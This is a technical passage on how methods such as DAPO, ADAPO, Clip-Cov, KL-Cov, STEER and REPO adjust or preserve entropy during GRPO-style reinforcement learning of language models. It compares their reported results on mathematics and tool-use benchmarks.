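Developers can also change how far each update moves a token's probability, instead of rewarding entropy. GRPO normally stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value when the model generated the batch. *DAPO* (2025) points out that a token with probability 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while a token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28 times and keeps the lower one at 0.8 times. If a token starting at 0.001 hit the upper limit in every batch, it would need 35 batches to reach a probability of 0.5 under the old limit and 26 under the new one.

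The clipping limits affect entropy even when the reward carries no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested them with random and real rewards, averaging three runs, and found that both limits changed entropy with both kinds of reward. The upper limit mostly stops successful rare tokens from becoming more likely, so loosening it raises entropy. The lower limit keeps unsuccessful rare tokens from becoming even rarer, so loosening it lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues confirmed both effects in their own runs.

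A fixed upper limit does not hold entropy at any particular level. In one of Petrenko and colleagues' experiments, entropy under DAPO rose out of control. Their variant, ADAPO, therefore adjusts the limit during training. The limit starts at 1.28 times a token's old probability, a margin of 0.28. ADAPO increases this margin by 5 per cent when entropy is below its starting level and reduces it by 5 per cent when entropy is above, keeping the limit between 1.2 and 1.32 times the old probability.

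### Restraining a few tokens

According to the covariance formula, entropy falls fastest when likely tokens have high advantages, so Cui and colleagues proposed restraining only the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), the usual setting picks them at random from the high-covariance tokens, up to at most two in every 10,000 tokens overall. KL-Cov keeps the tokens in the update but penalises changes to their probabilities. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) applies it to the two in every 10,000 tokens with the highest covariance.

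Such small selections depend on identifying the right tokens. The covariance formula predicted entropy changes between saved models well, but it may be much less accurate for individual tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.04 to 0.08 between the formula's estimates and the actual changes in entropy. The paper's own formula, which also accounts for the entropy at each position and for the clipping limits, reached 0.61 to 0.72. Its method, STEER, uses this second formula to give less weight to tokens that would change entropy sharply in either direction.

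Petrenko and colleagues' REPO changes the advantages instead:

new advantage = A(a) − β · [log π(a) − average of log π]

If a policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this adjustment with weight β = 0.1 adds about 0.20 to the less likely action's advantage and subtracts about 0.02 from the other's. One version is equivalent to an entropy bonus but saves memory because it needs only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Another, REPO-R, gives more credit to rare correct tokens and reduces the average penalty on rare incorrect ones. A controller doubles the weight when entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. It can also reverse the weight's sign so that the method lowers entropy.

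REPO-R scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO higher than DAPO, on tool-use tasks and competition mathematics. Preserving entropy helped more clearly on the tool-use tasks, perhaps because the Qwen3 models had already been trained heavily on mathematics. But the single-update method RLOO, run at higher numerical precision and without explicit entropy control, got the best tool-use results, solving 79 per cent of the normal test tasks and 71 per cent of the harder ones. Part of the benefit of entropy control may therefore come from repairing damage caused by repeated updates and rounding.

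### Which gains held up?

Jin and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same conditions, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. The table shows average results on five mathematics benchmarks and on two tests, of coding and instruction following. GRPO made four updates per batch unless the table lists a different number.

| Method | Entropy | Maths accuracy | Maths pass@64 | Other accuracy | Other pass@64 |
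|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 21.1 | 52.5 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 19.0 | 53.2 |
| Raised upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 18.6 | 49.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 19.5 | 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 19.2 | 51.6 |
| Adaptive bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 18.0 | 51.1 |

All four entropy methods kept far more entropy than GRPO, but none raised average accuracy in mathematics by more than 0.4 points. Their gains in pass@64 were larger, at 2.5 to 4.6 points. Clip-Cov solved 25 more of the 500 problems in MATH500, so these gains are not limited to the small competition tests. But making one update per batch gave a similar gain without any special method. All four methods also did worse than ordinary GRPO on coding and instruction-following.

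Hao and colleagues found similarly small differences in accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, averaged over two training runs. With the same model, GRPO scored 44.2, while an entropy bonus, KL-Cov, a raised upper limit and Clip-Cov scored between 44.4 and 45.7. With the larger Qwen2.5-14B, Clip-Cov scored 41.2, below GRPO's 42.9. STEER scored highest with both models, at 48.6 and 45.2, but Hao and colleagues designed that method themselves.

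The more recent *Not All Entropy Is Equal* also found that no method was consistently best. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy on models with 3 billion parameters, and KL-Cov on those with 7 billion. At the larger size, DAPO solved the most MATH500 problems when the model always chose its most likely token, but KL-Cov did better on pass@64. Another method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training and still solved 71 per cent of the problems.

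Clip-Cov also failed badly in one run. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 updates and did not recover. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, and almost all of them failed. Because the rewards were nearly identical, the model had little left to learn from, and few tokens met Clip-Cov's conditions for acting on them.

### Starting from a policy that has already collapsed

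Most of these tests measure how well a method preserves entropy, but a student that has copied a confident teacher needs to regain it. Methods that act only on sampled tokens are poorly suited to this. If all sixteen attempts by a 0.999/0.001 policy earn the same reward, GRPO gets no learning signal, and neither a higher clipping limit nor a covariance method provides one.

An entropy bonus calculated from all the logits still works in that case, but slowly. At a weight of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1, the bonus alone would take about 870 exact updates to bring the policy to 0.9/0.1, while setting the temperature to 3.1 does so immediately.

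Petrenko and colleagues tested how losing entropy on one task affects a model's learning on the next. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics or tool use, then took the best checkpoint and trained it on the other task, with three seeds per method. Models trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, whichever task came first. Those trained with DAPO, and especially REPO-R, began the second task with more entropy and learned more. Each model kept the same training method for both stages, so the advantage could come from a better starting checkpoint, continued entropy control during the second task, or both.
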